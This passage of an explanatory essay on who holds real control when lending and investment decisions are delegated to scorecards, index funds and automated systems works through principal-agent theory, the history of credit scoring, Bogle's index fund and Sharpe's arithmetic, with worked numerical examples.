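# Delegating investment and lending decisions to automated systems, and who ends up in control

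## What it means to delegate a decision and keep control of it

Lenders and investors hand many decisions about money to rules and programs. A lender may use a scorecard, a table that gives points for facts about a loan applicant, and grant the loan if the total is high enough. An index fund holds the securities on a published list in set proportions, without anyone picking among them. Execution algorithms split a large order for shares into small ones and choose when and where to send each. A robo-adviser is an online service that uses a program to manage a client's portfolio after the client fills in a questionnaire. The practice goes back to the 1950s, when American lenders began to buy scorecards. Since 2025 it has also included AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take actions, such as placing trades, towards a goal that the user states in words.

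Sellers of these systems usually promise higher returns, lower costs or fewer losses than the buyer's own judgement would bring. A system can deliver everything its seller promised and still leave the buyer unable, in practice, to refuse its recommendations. Economists developed most of the vocabulary for discussing this kind of control decades ago, while studying shareholders and managers, or bosses and subordinates.

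### A saver and a fund manager

A saver might put $20,000 into a mutual fund because she has neither the time nor the training to choose shares. She is the principal, the person or institution whose money or decision it is. The fund manager, who chooses for her, is the delegate. Economists usually call the delegate the "agent", a word that can now be confused with AI agents. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relationship as a contract in which one person engages another to perform a service on her behalf and gives the other some power to decide.

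Delegating an investment decision to a fund manager gives him discretion, the freedom to decide a case by his own judgement rather than by a fixed rule. How much he has depends on the fund, and he is nearly free if its only stated aim is "growth". A fixed rule moves discretion from the person who handles the case to whoever writes the rule. The manager of an index fund, for example, has almost nothing to choose, because someone else, usually the firm that publishes the index, has already decided which companies belong on it.

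The manager's interests differ somewhat from the saver's. He may want a larger fund because his fees grow with its size, or he may hold the same investments as his rivals to protect his job. Jensen and Meckling split the cost of such differences into three parts: what the principal (here, the saver) spends on watching and restraining the delegate, what the delegate spends on reassuring her (by paying for an audit, say), and the loss that remains because his decisions still differ from those that would serve her best. They count operating rules among the restraints. On that view, a scorecard begins as a lender's way to hold its own loan officers to a policy. If the lender buys the scorecard from another firm, though, that firm also becomes its delegate.

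This theory assumes two parties who each want something, so it needs some adjustment to fit a machine. A scorecard has no interests, but its results can still diverge from the lender's interest, for example because the firm that sells it has interests of its own, because the formula predicts only part of what the lender cares about, or because conditions have changed since the data were collected. It therefore makes sense to treat the system and the people who build and run it as the delegate.

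Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. They argue that when managers do not bear the main risk of their decisions, the organisations that survive have some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. A program that picks a trade, approves it and sends it to the market performs the first three steps, leaving only monitoring to anyone else.

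### The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal control is the legal or contractual right to decide. Effective control is the power to determine the decision in practice, whoever holds that right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call these formal authority and real authority. They begin by noting that shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

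In their model, this happens without anyone breaking a rule. A principal and a delegate face several possible projects that look identical until someone studies them. The principal learns which is best for her with probability E, and the delegate learns the payoffs with probability e. The principal keeps the right to decide. If she learns which project is best for her, she picks it. If she learns nothing and he learns the payoffs, he proposes the project he prefers and she accepts, since one chosen blindly could be much worse for her. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. The delegate's proposal therefore determines the choice when he knows the payoffs and she does not, which has probability (1−E)e.

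| Who settles the matter | E = 0.6, e = 0.7 | E = 0.1, e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, by her own choice: E | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The delegate, by his proposal: (1−E)e | 0.28 | 0.855 |
| Nobody, and no project goes ahead: (1−E)(1−e) | 0.12 | 0.045 |

The contract is the same in both columns, but the delegate effectively decides 28 per cent of the time in the first and about 86 per cent in the second. The principal's right to decide also matters much less in the second column, because it changes the outcome only when both parties know the payoffs and disagree. Both know with probability Ee, which is 0.42 in the first column and 0.095 in the second. If the principal had signed away her right entirely, and E and e had stayed the same, fewer than one decision in ten could have come out differently in the second case.

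Whether she should mind losing control depends on how well the delegate's favourite suits her. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of her best possible profit, B, that she can expect when his favourite goes ahead. Her expected profit, before the cost of her own research, is EB + (1−E)eαB. If B is 100 and α is 0.5, she expects 74 in the first column and about 53 in the second, so losing control lowers her expected profit by about 21. If α is 0.95, she expects about 87 in the first and 91 in the second, so she is better off giving up control. The break-even point is an α of roughly 0.87. A performance promise is therefore a claim that e and α are both high. A principal whose own E has fallen to 0.1 would struggle to test that claim, because she rarely knows what the best choice would have been.

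She also has good reason to let E fall. In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is (1−αe)B. With α at 0.8 and B at 100, it falls from 44 when e is 0.7 to 24 when e is 0.95. As the delegate improves, or as her trust in him grows, she checks less, and effective control gradually passes to him even though each reduction in checking is reasonable. Overload also reduces checking, because a principal with too many activities under her has little time to study each and ends up endorsing projects she would have rejected. Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where she can investigate only after the proposal arrives and delay reduces profit, a shorter deadline means a more cursory look, and if α is high enough she approves without looking at all. A lender with thousands of applications, or a trading desk with seconds to act, faces overload, urgency or both.

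Aghion and Tirole add a qualification in the principal's favour. If one of the projects would lose her money and the delegate can prove which one, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled it out. Her right to refuse is therefore of some use even when she knows nothing about the projects herself, provided that she can verify his proof. She cannot use it this way if he offers only a recommendation.

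Their argument for interfering less applies less well to software. In the model, a delegate works harder when the principal interferes less, because he expects his proposals to survive, and she can weigh this benefit against her loss of control. A scorecard has no motivation to lose when a loan officer overrules it. The firm that builds scorecards might invest less if lenders ignored them, but that effect is weaker and slower.

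### What the contract leaves open

The model concerns one decision at a time. Delegation that lasts for years raises a different difficulty, because no contract covers every case. *The costs and benefits of ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which the parties list in the contract, from residual rights, which cover everything else, and treats ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) framed the idea as a question about who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out.

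His illustration is a power plant that locates beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for quantity, quality and price. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention it. High-ash coal costs less to mine but more to burn. The mine's owner may supply it anyway or demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, and the plant's owner can do little about it because hauling coal from elsewhere costs too much. The mine's owner can extract that price because he both holds the residual right over the mine and has a buyer that depends on it. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, the gap in the contract would have done no harm, but the mine's manager would have had less reason to think of improvements.

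A lender that has rebuilt its procedures around a purchased score is in a position similar to the plant's. Its contract may fix the price of each score but include little about how the vendor will revise the formula. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, finds a similar gap in commercial language models that firms use for advice on decisions. The vendor sets limits on the model's recommendations through training, the firm writes the instructions and the workflow, and the employee asks the questions. Neither the firm nor the employee can relax the vendor's limits. Park calls this arrangement stacked delegation. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider agents that act inside a user's online account, where the platform is a third party that may shut the agent out.

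A principal who dislikes what a delegate does can leave or complain, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means taking the money or the decision away. Voice covers protest, votes and any other attempt to change the delegate's conduct from within. A saver in a mutual fund has an unusually strong form of exit. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explains in *Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* that investors sell their shares back to the fund itself, at a price the fund must calculate each business day. Fama and Jensen point out that such a sale takes assets out of the manager's control, and that each saver can do it alone. When someone sells shares in an ordinary company, they go to another investor and the managers keep control of the company's assets.

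When leaving is this easy, few people bother to seek a say in how an institution is run. Fama and Jensen cite two savings and loan associations whose annual meetings drew four depositors in total in more than a decade. Staying away may be harmless for a depositor who can withdraw tomorrow, but having a say matters more when leaving is costly, as it is for the power plant.

### Five questions about control

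Some of the people most affected by an automated decision never delegated anything. In credit scoring, the principal is the lender, whose money is at stake and who chose the scorecard. The applicant is subject to the decision, but she did not hire whoever scores her, so she cannot dismiss them. Her protection has to come from the law or from competition between lenders, and competition helps her less if other lenders use the same score.

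Five questions distinguish the kinds of control a principal may keep or lose. The answers for the saver and her fund manager follow.

1. Who sets the goal? The fund's founders chose it when they decided whether the fund would seek growth or income, or would match an index. The saver's part was to pick this fund over others.
2. Who can change the rule? Under the U.S. Code's *Changes in investment policy*, a fund needs a majority vote of its shares before it makes certain changes of policy. Within the policy, the manager can change his methods without asking her.
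3. Who can override a single decision? The saver cannot stop the purchase of one company's shares. The manager's superiors can, although reversing a trade after the event costs money. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal facing such a cost steps in only when the damage from the decision is larger still, and lets smaller mistakes stand.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? She can, on any business day, perhaps with a tax bill. The fund can also leave its manager: another part of the U.S. Code lets the board, or a majority vote of the shares, end the adviser's contract without penalty on at most sixty days' notice.
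5. Who bears the loss? She does. The manager may lose fees or his job, but the fall in the value of the shares is hers.

The answers can point to different people. The saver has almost no say over particular decisions but is almost completely free to leave, which many people would consider a fair bargain. A bank that must use a certain score to sell its loans might be in the reverse position, where a loan officer can reject any applicant but the bank cannot give up the score. In lending, the fifth question has two answers, because the lender loses when a borrower defaults and an applicant loses when the lender wrongly rejects her.

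### Other reasons to delegate

The promise of better performance is only one possible reason to delegate a decision. A lender may adopt a program whose decisions are no better than its staff's because it costs less per application. The law may require a documented rule, or protect firms that follow an approved one. A principal may also delegate by default, without having thought about it, as when an employer enrols a worker in a retirement fund and she never picks a different one. Competition can force a lender to automate if its rivals answer applicants in minutes while its own officers take a week. And a decision-maker may want to be able to defend a bad loan by showing that they followed the formula. Researchers have tried to isolate some of these motives in laboratory experiments.

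People's reasons for delegating a decision affect how they respond to disappointing results. An investor who delegated only for better returns should stop if those returns don't appear. A lender that adopted a score because the buyers of its loans insist on it cannot easily stop, and a manager who wanted protection from blame may see no reason to. How people responded to a bad run is therefore some evidence of why they delegated, though it is weak evidence where stopping was difficult.

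## Scorecards replace the loan officer's judgement, 1941 to 1989

An American who wanted a small loan in the 1930s gave the lender facts about his job, debts and family, and a loan officer or credit manager decided whether to trust him. Most of these loans were for less than $500, so a long investigation would have cost too much. Durand (1941), in *Scope and Purpose of the Study*, wrote that lenders relied on "experience and intuition", sometimes with a mechanical routine to help them weigh the facts.

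Lenders believed that an experienced officer could judge a borrower's character. *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941) lists the "three C's" that credit writers spoke of as character, capacity and capital. When 126 banks ranked what they looked for apart from income, moral characteristics such as reputation and past payment record came well ahead of finances and employment, though Durand warned that grouping the answers differently would change the order. Josh Lauer, who has written a history of the subject, says in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that credit managers tried to infer whether a person was organised, mature and responsible. They could also reject applicants because of their race, their sex or a suspicion that they drank.

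Some companies already scored applicants, giving professionals more points than labourers. Kiviat (2019) notes that the designers chose which characteristics to score partly for what they thought these revealed about an applicant's moral character.

### Testing the lenders' opinions

David Durand, a doctoral student working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute, checked such opinions against the records of about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders. Some of the loans had been repaid properly and some had not, and he compared the two groups one characteristic at a time. If borrowers who had held their jobs for a long time were more common among the good loans than among the bad, he treated long service as a favourable sign.

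*Summary of Findings* (Durand, 1941) found that lenders were right about steady employment but less reliable on other points. They worried more about an applicant's debts than his assets, yet having a bank account was one of the better signs that an applicant would repay. Bankers almost ignored sex and years at the same address, though both mattered (women repaid better than men). Income made no difference in most of the cash-loan samples, partly, Durand thought, because lenders had already turned away the very poor.

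He also combined the characteristics into rating formulae using discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups. The formulae worked better than any single characteristic, but he expected them to interest students of statistics more than credit executives. They left out character and past payment record, for which he had no data, and few lenders would have understood the mathematics. His more lasting objection was that the loans all came from applicants whom a lender had approved. A formula fitted to them could weed out a few more bad risks after the loan officer had made his selection, but it couldn't replace the officer.

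*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, made a more general case for formulas. It reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people's predictions with a formula's, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the people or better. Meehl's subject was not lending, but loan officers also have to weigh a few facts about each of many applicants, and they never learn whether the ones they rejected would have repaid.

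### Fifty letters and one reply

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956, with about $2,400. Both came from operations research, which uses mathematics to improve repeated decisions. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) describes how they disliked consultants who delivered only advice and wanted to install something a client could use. They wrote to fifty large lenders, offering to quote the odds that an applicant would repay, and one replied.

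Fair, Isaac supplied scorecards to a St. Louis subsidiary of American Investment, the country's fourth-largest finance company, according to *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history that draws on interviews with the firm's former staff. By 1958 Fair, Isaac had installed one scorecard for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana. By 1969 seven regional cards covered American Investment's 800 offices.

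Before building a scorecard, the lender and the analysts had to decide what counted as a bad loan. The threshold might be one missed payment or three months without a payment. The analysts then chose a few branches, took files on both good and bad loans, and recorded what the lender had known on the day of the application and how the loan stood later. Until the mid-1970s, this meant photographing handwritten records page by page. Women working at home then converted the records into codes for punched cards, for a few cents a file.

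The points for an answer depend on how much more common it is among good loans than among bad ones. The retailer Montgomery Ward, an early customer, gave Congress an illustration in which home owners held 90 per cent of the good accounts and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Learning that an applicant owns her home therefore multiplies the odds that she will repay by 90/20, or 4.5, while learning that she doesn't multiplies them by 10/80, or one-eighth. If men hold 60 per cent of both the good and the bad accounts, an applicant's sex doesn't change the odds and earns no points.

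A clerk in a small-town office could add up a column of figures but was likely to make mistakes in multiplying. The card avoids the problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Fair, Isaac commonly set the scale so that every 20 points doubled the odds. Suppose that 600 points means odds of 30 to 1, or thirty good loans for each bad one. Then

odds = 30 × 2^((score − 600)/20).

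On this scale, owning a home adds about 43 points and not owning one subtracts 60, if home ownership is unrelated to the other answers. In practice it is related to some of them, such as years at the same address, so analysts fit all the answers together to avoid counting the same advantage twice. The differences on real cards were usually smaller. A sample card that Fair, Isaac printed in 1977 gave 34 points to an applicant with both a current and a savings account and 10 to one with neither. If 20 points double the odds, that 24-point gap multiplies them by about 2.3.

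Now suppose that 1,000 people apply, 200 at each of five scores.

| Score | Odds of a good loan | Chance of a bad loan | Expected bad loans per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% | 23.5 |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | 12.5 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | 6.5 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.3 |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% | 1.7 |

With a cutoff of 600, the lender approves 600 people and can expect about 11 bad loans. Lowering the cutoff to 580 adds 200 borrowers and 12 or 13 bad loans. The extra group breaks even if a bad loan loses 15 times what a good one earns, and is profitable if it loses less. Someone at the lender still has to choose the cutoff, using the odds from the scorecard.

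The cutoff of 600 also turns away 400 people, of whom about 36 would have defaulted and 364 would have repaid.

### What lenders gained

Fair, Isaac told lenders that they could lend the same amount with fewer defaults, or lend more at the same default rate. Scoring was also quick, and it treated applicants in every branch alike. Some lenders saved money by scoring the application form first and buying credit reports, at two or three dollars each, only when the decision was still in doubt. One former analyst told Poon that this saving sometimes paid for the scorecard, which cost roughly $32,000 to develop.

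The best-known figure for the gain in accuracy comes from Peter McCorkell, then general counsel of Fair, Isaac, which sold scoring systems. He wrote in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003) that scoring consistently improved on human judgement by 20 to 30 per cent, either in fewer delinquent loans or in more approvals. He also cited a comparison of eight loan portfolios in which scoring would have done better for low- and moderate-income applicants every time. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, objected that these lenders were already looking to replace their old systems, so scoring was probably being compared with poor judgement. Fewer defaults also do not necessarily mean higher profits, and Poon found that lenders' cost accounts were too rough to show how much money a lower default rate saved.

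Early customers kept buying scorecards, which is some evidence that scoring worked. American Investment went from two cards to seven, and Montgomery Ward, which signed its first contract in 1960, eventually had 26. Both could see their own losses and would probably have stopped buying if these had grown. Scoring probably reduced defaults for large lenders with good records, though by how much is uncertain.

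A scorecard was also accurate only for the business that had supplied its data. A vice-president of Republic Bank of Dallas told Congress, with some amazement, that the scorecard built for its credit-card customers did not separate good credit risks from bad among customers with another kind of credit line.

### The law gives lenders another reason

Many lenders remained doubtful about credit scoring until the 1970s, when laws against discrimination in lending gave them a reason to use it that had little to do with accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance.

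Fair, Isaac and its customers opposed many of these bans. They argued that a scorecard should include whatever predicted repayment, and that no applicant failed because of a single characteristic. At a Senate hearing in 1978, Fair confirmed that he thought lenders should be free to use race.

The firm's own work had given some grounds for leaving race out of scorecards. Around 1970 an executive at Household Finance, a large consumer lender, said he felt that black borrowers repaid less well than white borrowers in the same circumstances. Isaac's team built one scorecard with race and one without, and the results were identical. Poon points out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the data covered only people Household had already approved. If its officers had demanded more of black applicants, those they approved would have repaid well. Durand had raised the same problem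 in 1941.

The Federal Reserve's detailed rules, known as Regulation B, divide lending systems into two classes. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a scoring system must pass four tests (Federal Reserve, 2010). The lender must compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, have a legitimate business purpose such as reducing bad debts, use accepted statistical methods, and recheck the system from time to time. Any other system, including a home-made points table, counts as judgemental.

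Passing gave a system only a small formal privilege. A sound system may use age to predict repayment, provided that it does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over, while a judgemental lender may consider age only for narrower purposes. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* notes that the definition is irrelevant to a system that leaves age out. The official commentary, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2014), which now administers the regulation, applies the Act to scorecards and judgemental lending alike.

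The larger advantage of a scorecard was in defending a lawsuit. Congress had indicated that courts should apply an "effects test" taken from employment law, under which a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended that effect. (The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule of 2026, has since amended the provisions on this point.) A lender with a scorecard could produce the loan records behind each point and show that it had treated every applicant by the same rule, whereas a lender that relied on its officers had to explain thousands of separate judgements. In 1976 the trade magazine *Banking* advised any bank with a significant volume of consumer loans to start scoring "fast, and well".

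Robert Sanderson, a former Fair, Isaac executive, told Poon that the Act had pushed reluctant lenders into scoring because it let them show that they treated applicants consistently. Congress never required scoring, and a federal commission had warned in 1972 that requiring it would hurt small lenders who could not afford the analysis. Fair testified that by 1978 lenders were using scores in 20 to 30 per cent of consumer credit decisions. Since many lenders had legal reasons to use scores, the spread of scoring after 1974 is weak evidence that it predicted repayment better than loan officers did.

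### From the branch to head office

Executives wanted more control over lending even before anyone offered them a scorecard. In 1957, one banker complained that a bank was in an awkward position when its credit information was in the head of an employee who had fallen ill. Written policies helped a little, but each office interpreted them in its own way, and an instruction to reduce losses did not help an officer assess a particular applicant.

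With a scorecard, head office could set the same cutoff score for every branch. If losses rose, it could raise the cutoff, and it had an estimate of how each change would affect the number of customers and defaults. Poon argues that Fair, Isaac designed the card to give head office this control rather than to save clerks' labour.

Branch officers had been used to managing a loan over its whole life, adjusting its size and terms, chasing late payments and renegotiating when a borrower got into trouble. The scorecard took the final decision away from the branch and also narrowed attention to the moment of application and to facts about the applicant alone.

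Head office in turn came to depend on Fair, Isaac, which had the computers and the skill to build the next scorecard. This dependence was limited at first because the lender held the finished scorecard and could read the points. In the 1980s Fair, Isaac began offering ready-made scorecards that ran on the credit bureaus' computers and helped banks choose whom to send credit-card offers. Small lenders could now afford to score, but they were paying to use a formula that somebody else held and that was based on the records of people who were not their customers.

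### When officers overrule the score

A loan officer who approved a doubtful applicant in 1950 was using his judgement. Once lenders set a cutoff score, the same approval became an override, which head office could count and question. Lenders call it a low-side override when an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a high-side override when he rejects one who scored above it.

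The case for letting loan officers override a scorecard rests on soft information, which officers learn by talking to people and cannot easily record on a form. A scorecard may count a missed payment the same way even if a death in the family or a medical bill caused it. Meehl accepted that there were such exceptions. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. James Wheaton, of a non-profit lender in Chicago, made a similar argument about mortgages in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring and Model Development and Maintenance* (2003). He thought human judgement was essential for first-time buyers in low-income neighbourhoods because no model measured their determination to keep a home.

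Wheaton was much less willing to let officers reject people who had passed, because they might do so out of prejudice. A case that the Justice Department settled with Deposit Guaranty National Bank in 1999 illustrates the risk. The bank used scores but let its officers override them freely in both directions, and the department complained about those overrides. The bank's successor limited who could override a score and reviewed the overrides.

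A lender can test whether low-side overrides improve repayment. On the scale above, about 10 of 160 loans approved at 580 points should go bad. If only 5 of the loans the officers chose go bad, the officers probably knew something useful, but if 20 do, the lender should stop the overrides. Wheaton recommended comparing overridden loans with the rest. High-side overrides are harder to assess because a rejected applicant leaves no repayment record. McCorkell blamed overrides for discrimination claims but gave no repayment figures for them. Meehl's studies mostly compared people with formulas, so they do not settle whether people can improve on a formula by occasionally correcting it. The case for restricting overrides was therefore stronger on fairness than on losses.

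### Who was in control

For a finance company with its own scorecard in about 1980, the five questions have these answers.

1. Who sets the goal? Head office, which decides what counts as a bad loan and how many it will accept.
2. Who can change the rule? Head office can move the cutoff at once. Changing the points means going back to Fair, Isaac or a competitor with a new sample of loans, and Congress can forbid the use of a characteristic altogether.
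3. Who can override a single decision? The loan officer, within limits that head office sets. The applicant cannot.
4. Who can leave, and at what cost? The lender can return to judgement, but it gives up a legal defence and may no longer have staff with the experience. A rejected applicant can try another lender, whose card will give different points. That became less useful after 1989, as lenders began to buy the same score.
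5. Who bears the loss? The lender bears the cost of defaults and the applicant that of a mistaken rejection, which no lender's accounts record.

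## The index fund and the case against choosing stocks, 1971 to 2008

Lenders bought scorecards hoping to judge applicants better, but index funds grew out of the suspicion that investors were paying professionals to judge companies and getting little or nothing for the money. That suspicion was decades old by 1971. As Ganti recounts in *Measuring the Managers* (2026), Alfred Cowles tested the records of stock market forecasters in 1933 and concluded that even the best had probably been lucky. For decades, though, an investor who agreed with Cowles had few ways to own a wide range of shares without paying a professional to choose them.

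### How an index fund works

An index is the list that an index fund copies. The best known, the S&P 500, consists of about 500 large American companies. Each company's weight, or share of the total, depends on the market value of its publicly tradable shares.

An index might consist of three companies worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion. A fund tracking it with $10 million would put $6 million into the first, $3 million into the second and $1 million into the third. If the first company's share price then doubled, that company would make up 75 per cent of the index ($1,200 billion out of $1,600 billion). It would also make up 75 per cent of the fund ($12 million out of $16 million), so the manager would not need to trade.

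The manager trades when savers add or withdraw money, when the index's publisher changes the list, and when a company's weight shifts because it has issued or bought back shares. The fund costs very little to run because it has no analysts to pay and does little trading.

The way an index fund weights its shares affects how much it has to trade. In an early attempt in 1971, Wells Fargo, a Californian bank, invested $6 million from the pension fund of the luggage maker Samsonite in equal amounts across roughly 1,500 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. As prices changed, the bank had to trade to keep the amounts equal. If a fund holds $3 million of each of three shares and one doubles, the manager has to sell $2 million of it and buy $1 million of each of the others. Doing this across 1,500 companies was laborious, and expensive at the commissions brokers then charged. In 1976 the bank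 gave up and switched to the S&P 500, which weights companies by market value.

### Bogle's first sale

The idea reached a wider audience in 1974, a terrible year for American investors. In *Challenge to investment judgment* (1974), a talk recorded that August, the economist Paul Samuelson noted that the Dow Jones average had dropped below 700, from 1,050 two or three years before. The *Journal of Portfolio Management* first appeared that autumn. Its editor wrote that the profession's dismal record over the past five years "needs no elaboration" (quoted on the blog The Irrelevant Investor).

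Samuelson's article in the same issue, "Challenge to Judgment", asked some large foundation to set up a portfolio that tracked the S&P 500. The portfolio would be "a naïve model against which their in-house gunslingers can measure their prowess" (quoted in Macmillan Learning's *Paul Samuelson and the Birth of the Index Fund*, 2011). Samuelson also wanted evidence that professionals could beat it.

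John Bogle, who had just founded the fund company Vanguard, took up the challenge. In a letter reprinted by the economics website Econlib, he wrote that Samuelson's demand for "brute evidence" had inspired him. He said he did not learn of the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know, until a decade later. He also had a business reason, because Wellington Management had fired him in 1974 and the settlement let Vanguard administer Wellington's funds but left Wellington managing their investments. Bogle argued that an index fund stayed within those limits because nobody would be managing it.

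Bogle's First Index Investment Trust began operating on 31 August 1976. He had hoped to raise as much as $150 million, according to the magazine Financial Advisor, but raised $11.3 million. That was too little to buy all 500 stocks in the index in ordinary lots, so the fund started with a sample of them.

Other managers scorned the fund, which critics called "Bogle's Folly", according to IFA, an investment adviser. One critic, Stanford Calderwood, objected that an investor who switched to an index fund was "merely trading one set of risks for another". He had a point, since an index fund falls as far as its index and nobody can move the fund's money into cash beforehand. Edward Johnson, chairman of the rival firm Fidelity, doubted that most investors would be satisfied with average returns. By 2004, when Bogle gave the lecture *As The Index Fund Moves from Heresy to Dogma*, the fund was the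 largest mutual fund in the world.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the Stanford economist William Sharpe explained why an investor who accepts the market's return will usually finish ahead of the middle of the field, rather than in the middle as Johnson assumed in his remark. Sharpe defined a passive investor as one who holds every security in the market in proportion to its value, and an active investor as anyone else. His argument then has four steps.

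1. The market's return is the average of all investors' returns, counting each dollar equally.
2. Every passive investor earns the market's return, before costs.
3. Active investors hold whatever passive investors don't, and together those holdings have the same proportions as the market. As a group, then, active investors also earn the market's return before costs.
4. Active investors pay more for research, trading and management. After costs, the average active dollar earns less than the average passive dollar.

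Suppose the whole market is worth $1,000 billion, passive investors own $400 billion of it, and the market rises by 10 per cent. Passive investors gain $40 billion, which leaves $60 billion for the active investors, or 10 per cent of their $600 billion. If half of the active money earns 12 per cent, the other half can earn only 8 per cent.

This argument holds even if prices are wrong and managers are competent. Sharpe opened by listing objections to index funds, including that the case for them rested on "complex and unrealistic theories of equilibrium in capital markets", but he used only addition and division to make his own case. Skilled managers may well exist, but their gains come from other active investors, and a saver has to identify those managers in advance.

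The difference in costs looks small in any one year. Suppose the market returns 10 per cent every year, an index fund charges 0.1 per cent and an active fund charges 1 per cent. The $20,000 held by the saver from the first section would grow to the following sums.

| Years | Market return, no fee | Index fund, 9.9% a year | Active fund, 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $51,900 | $51,400 | $47,300 |
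| 20 | $134,500 | $132,100 | $112,100 |
| 30 | $349,000 | $339,600 | $265,400 |

After 30 years she has about $74,000 less in the active fund than she would have had in the index fund, a gap of more than three times what she put in. A fee that takes a tenth of each year's return has cost her almost a quarter of the final sum, because she also loses the growth on the fees she has paid. One per cent was an ordinary charge for an equity fund in the 1990s. Average fees have since fallen, and Swedroe notes in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that some index funds now charge a few hundredths of one per cent, or nothing.

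An index fund offers only the market's return, less a small fee. A buyer can check each year whether she got it by comparing the fund's return with the market's, and Sharpe's arithmetic gives her a reason to expect the fund to beat most of the alternatives. An active manager promises alpha, the part of a return left after subtracting what general market and style exposure would have earned. To believe him, she needs evidence that he has skill and will keep it, and a few good years are weak evidence of either.

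The promise is also relative. In 2008 funds that tracked the S&P 500 lost about 37 per cent, exactly as they should have.

### The scorecard on active managers

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, has reported since 2002 how many active American funds beat its indices, in reports called SPIVA. The SPIVA figures for funds that invest in large US companies come from *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026) and, for the latest half-year, *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026).

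| Period | Active large-company funds behind the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 67% |
| 2025 | 79% |
| 3 years to the end of 2025 | 67% |
| 5 years | 89% |
| 20 years | 93% |

Over the 15 years to December 2024, most active managers did worse than their index in every category of fund that S&P Dow Jones Indices covers. Most of those investing in large companies did beat the index in 2005, 2007 and 2009, but in 2008, when they could have sold before the crash, 56 per cent did worse.

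S&P Dow Jones Indices earns licence fees from index funds, so these results are good for its business. Morningstar, a research firm, uses a stricter test that compares active funds with real index funds, which charge fees, and finds much the same. Three-quarters of active funds trailed index funds over ten years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

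The SPIVA percentages need some care because S&P counts every fund that closed or merged as a loser. Ganti explains that this keeps the results from being inflated by counting only the surviving funds. The method is sensible, but some of the funds may have been ahead of the index when they closed. Over 20 years, most of the underperformance among funds with a broad mix of large companies came from funds that no longer existed. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Swedroe reports that over the 20 years to 2025 the average domestic fund trailed its index by 2.59 percentage points a year, or by 1.47 points when funds are weighted by size. The second figure is closer to what Sharpe was describing, since he counted dollars rather than funds, and fees and trading costs probably account for most of it.

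Sharpe's argument also allows some groups of active funds to beat the market, provided other active investors trail it. Ganti and colleagues found that only 38 per cent of emerging-market funds fell behind their index in the first half of 2026.

The promise has held, and savers have moved a great deal of money into index funds. According to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026), index funds held $21.9 trillion in June 2026, or 53.7 per cent of the assets of long-term American funds. Among funds that invest in American shares, the figure was 63.8 per cent. Some of that money came from savers who had not compared costs. Employers enrolled many workers by default in retirement funds that hold index funds, and many financial advisers stopped relying on commissions from the funds they sold, which had discouraged them from recommending cheap ones. The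 inflows are therefore weaker evidence for index funds than the returns are.

Funds own only part of the stock market, so index funds' share of the whole market is much smaller. Chinco and Sammon (2024), in *The Passive Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, put it at 16 per cent in 2021. They then estimated how much money must be following an index to produce the trading that occurs on days when the index changes its list. This included pension funds that run their own index portfolios and active managers who quietly copy an index, and it raised the estimate to 33.5 per cent.

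### When passive funds have to trade

Sharpe's second step assumes that a passive investor already owns the whole market and never needs to trade. Lasse Heje Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that the market keeps changing. Companies list, issue shares and buy them back, and index publishers change which stocks they include, so passive investors have to trade regularly, and they may get worse prices than the active investors they trade with.

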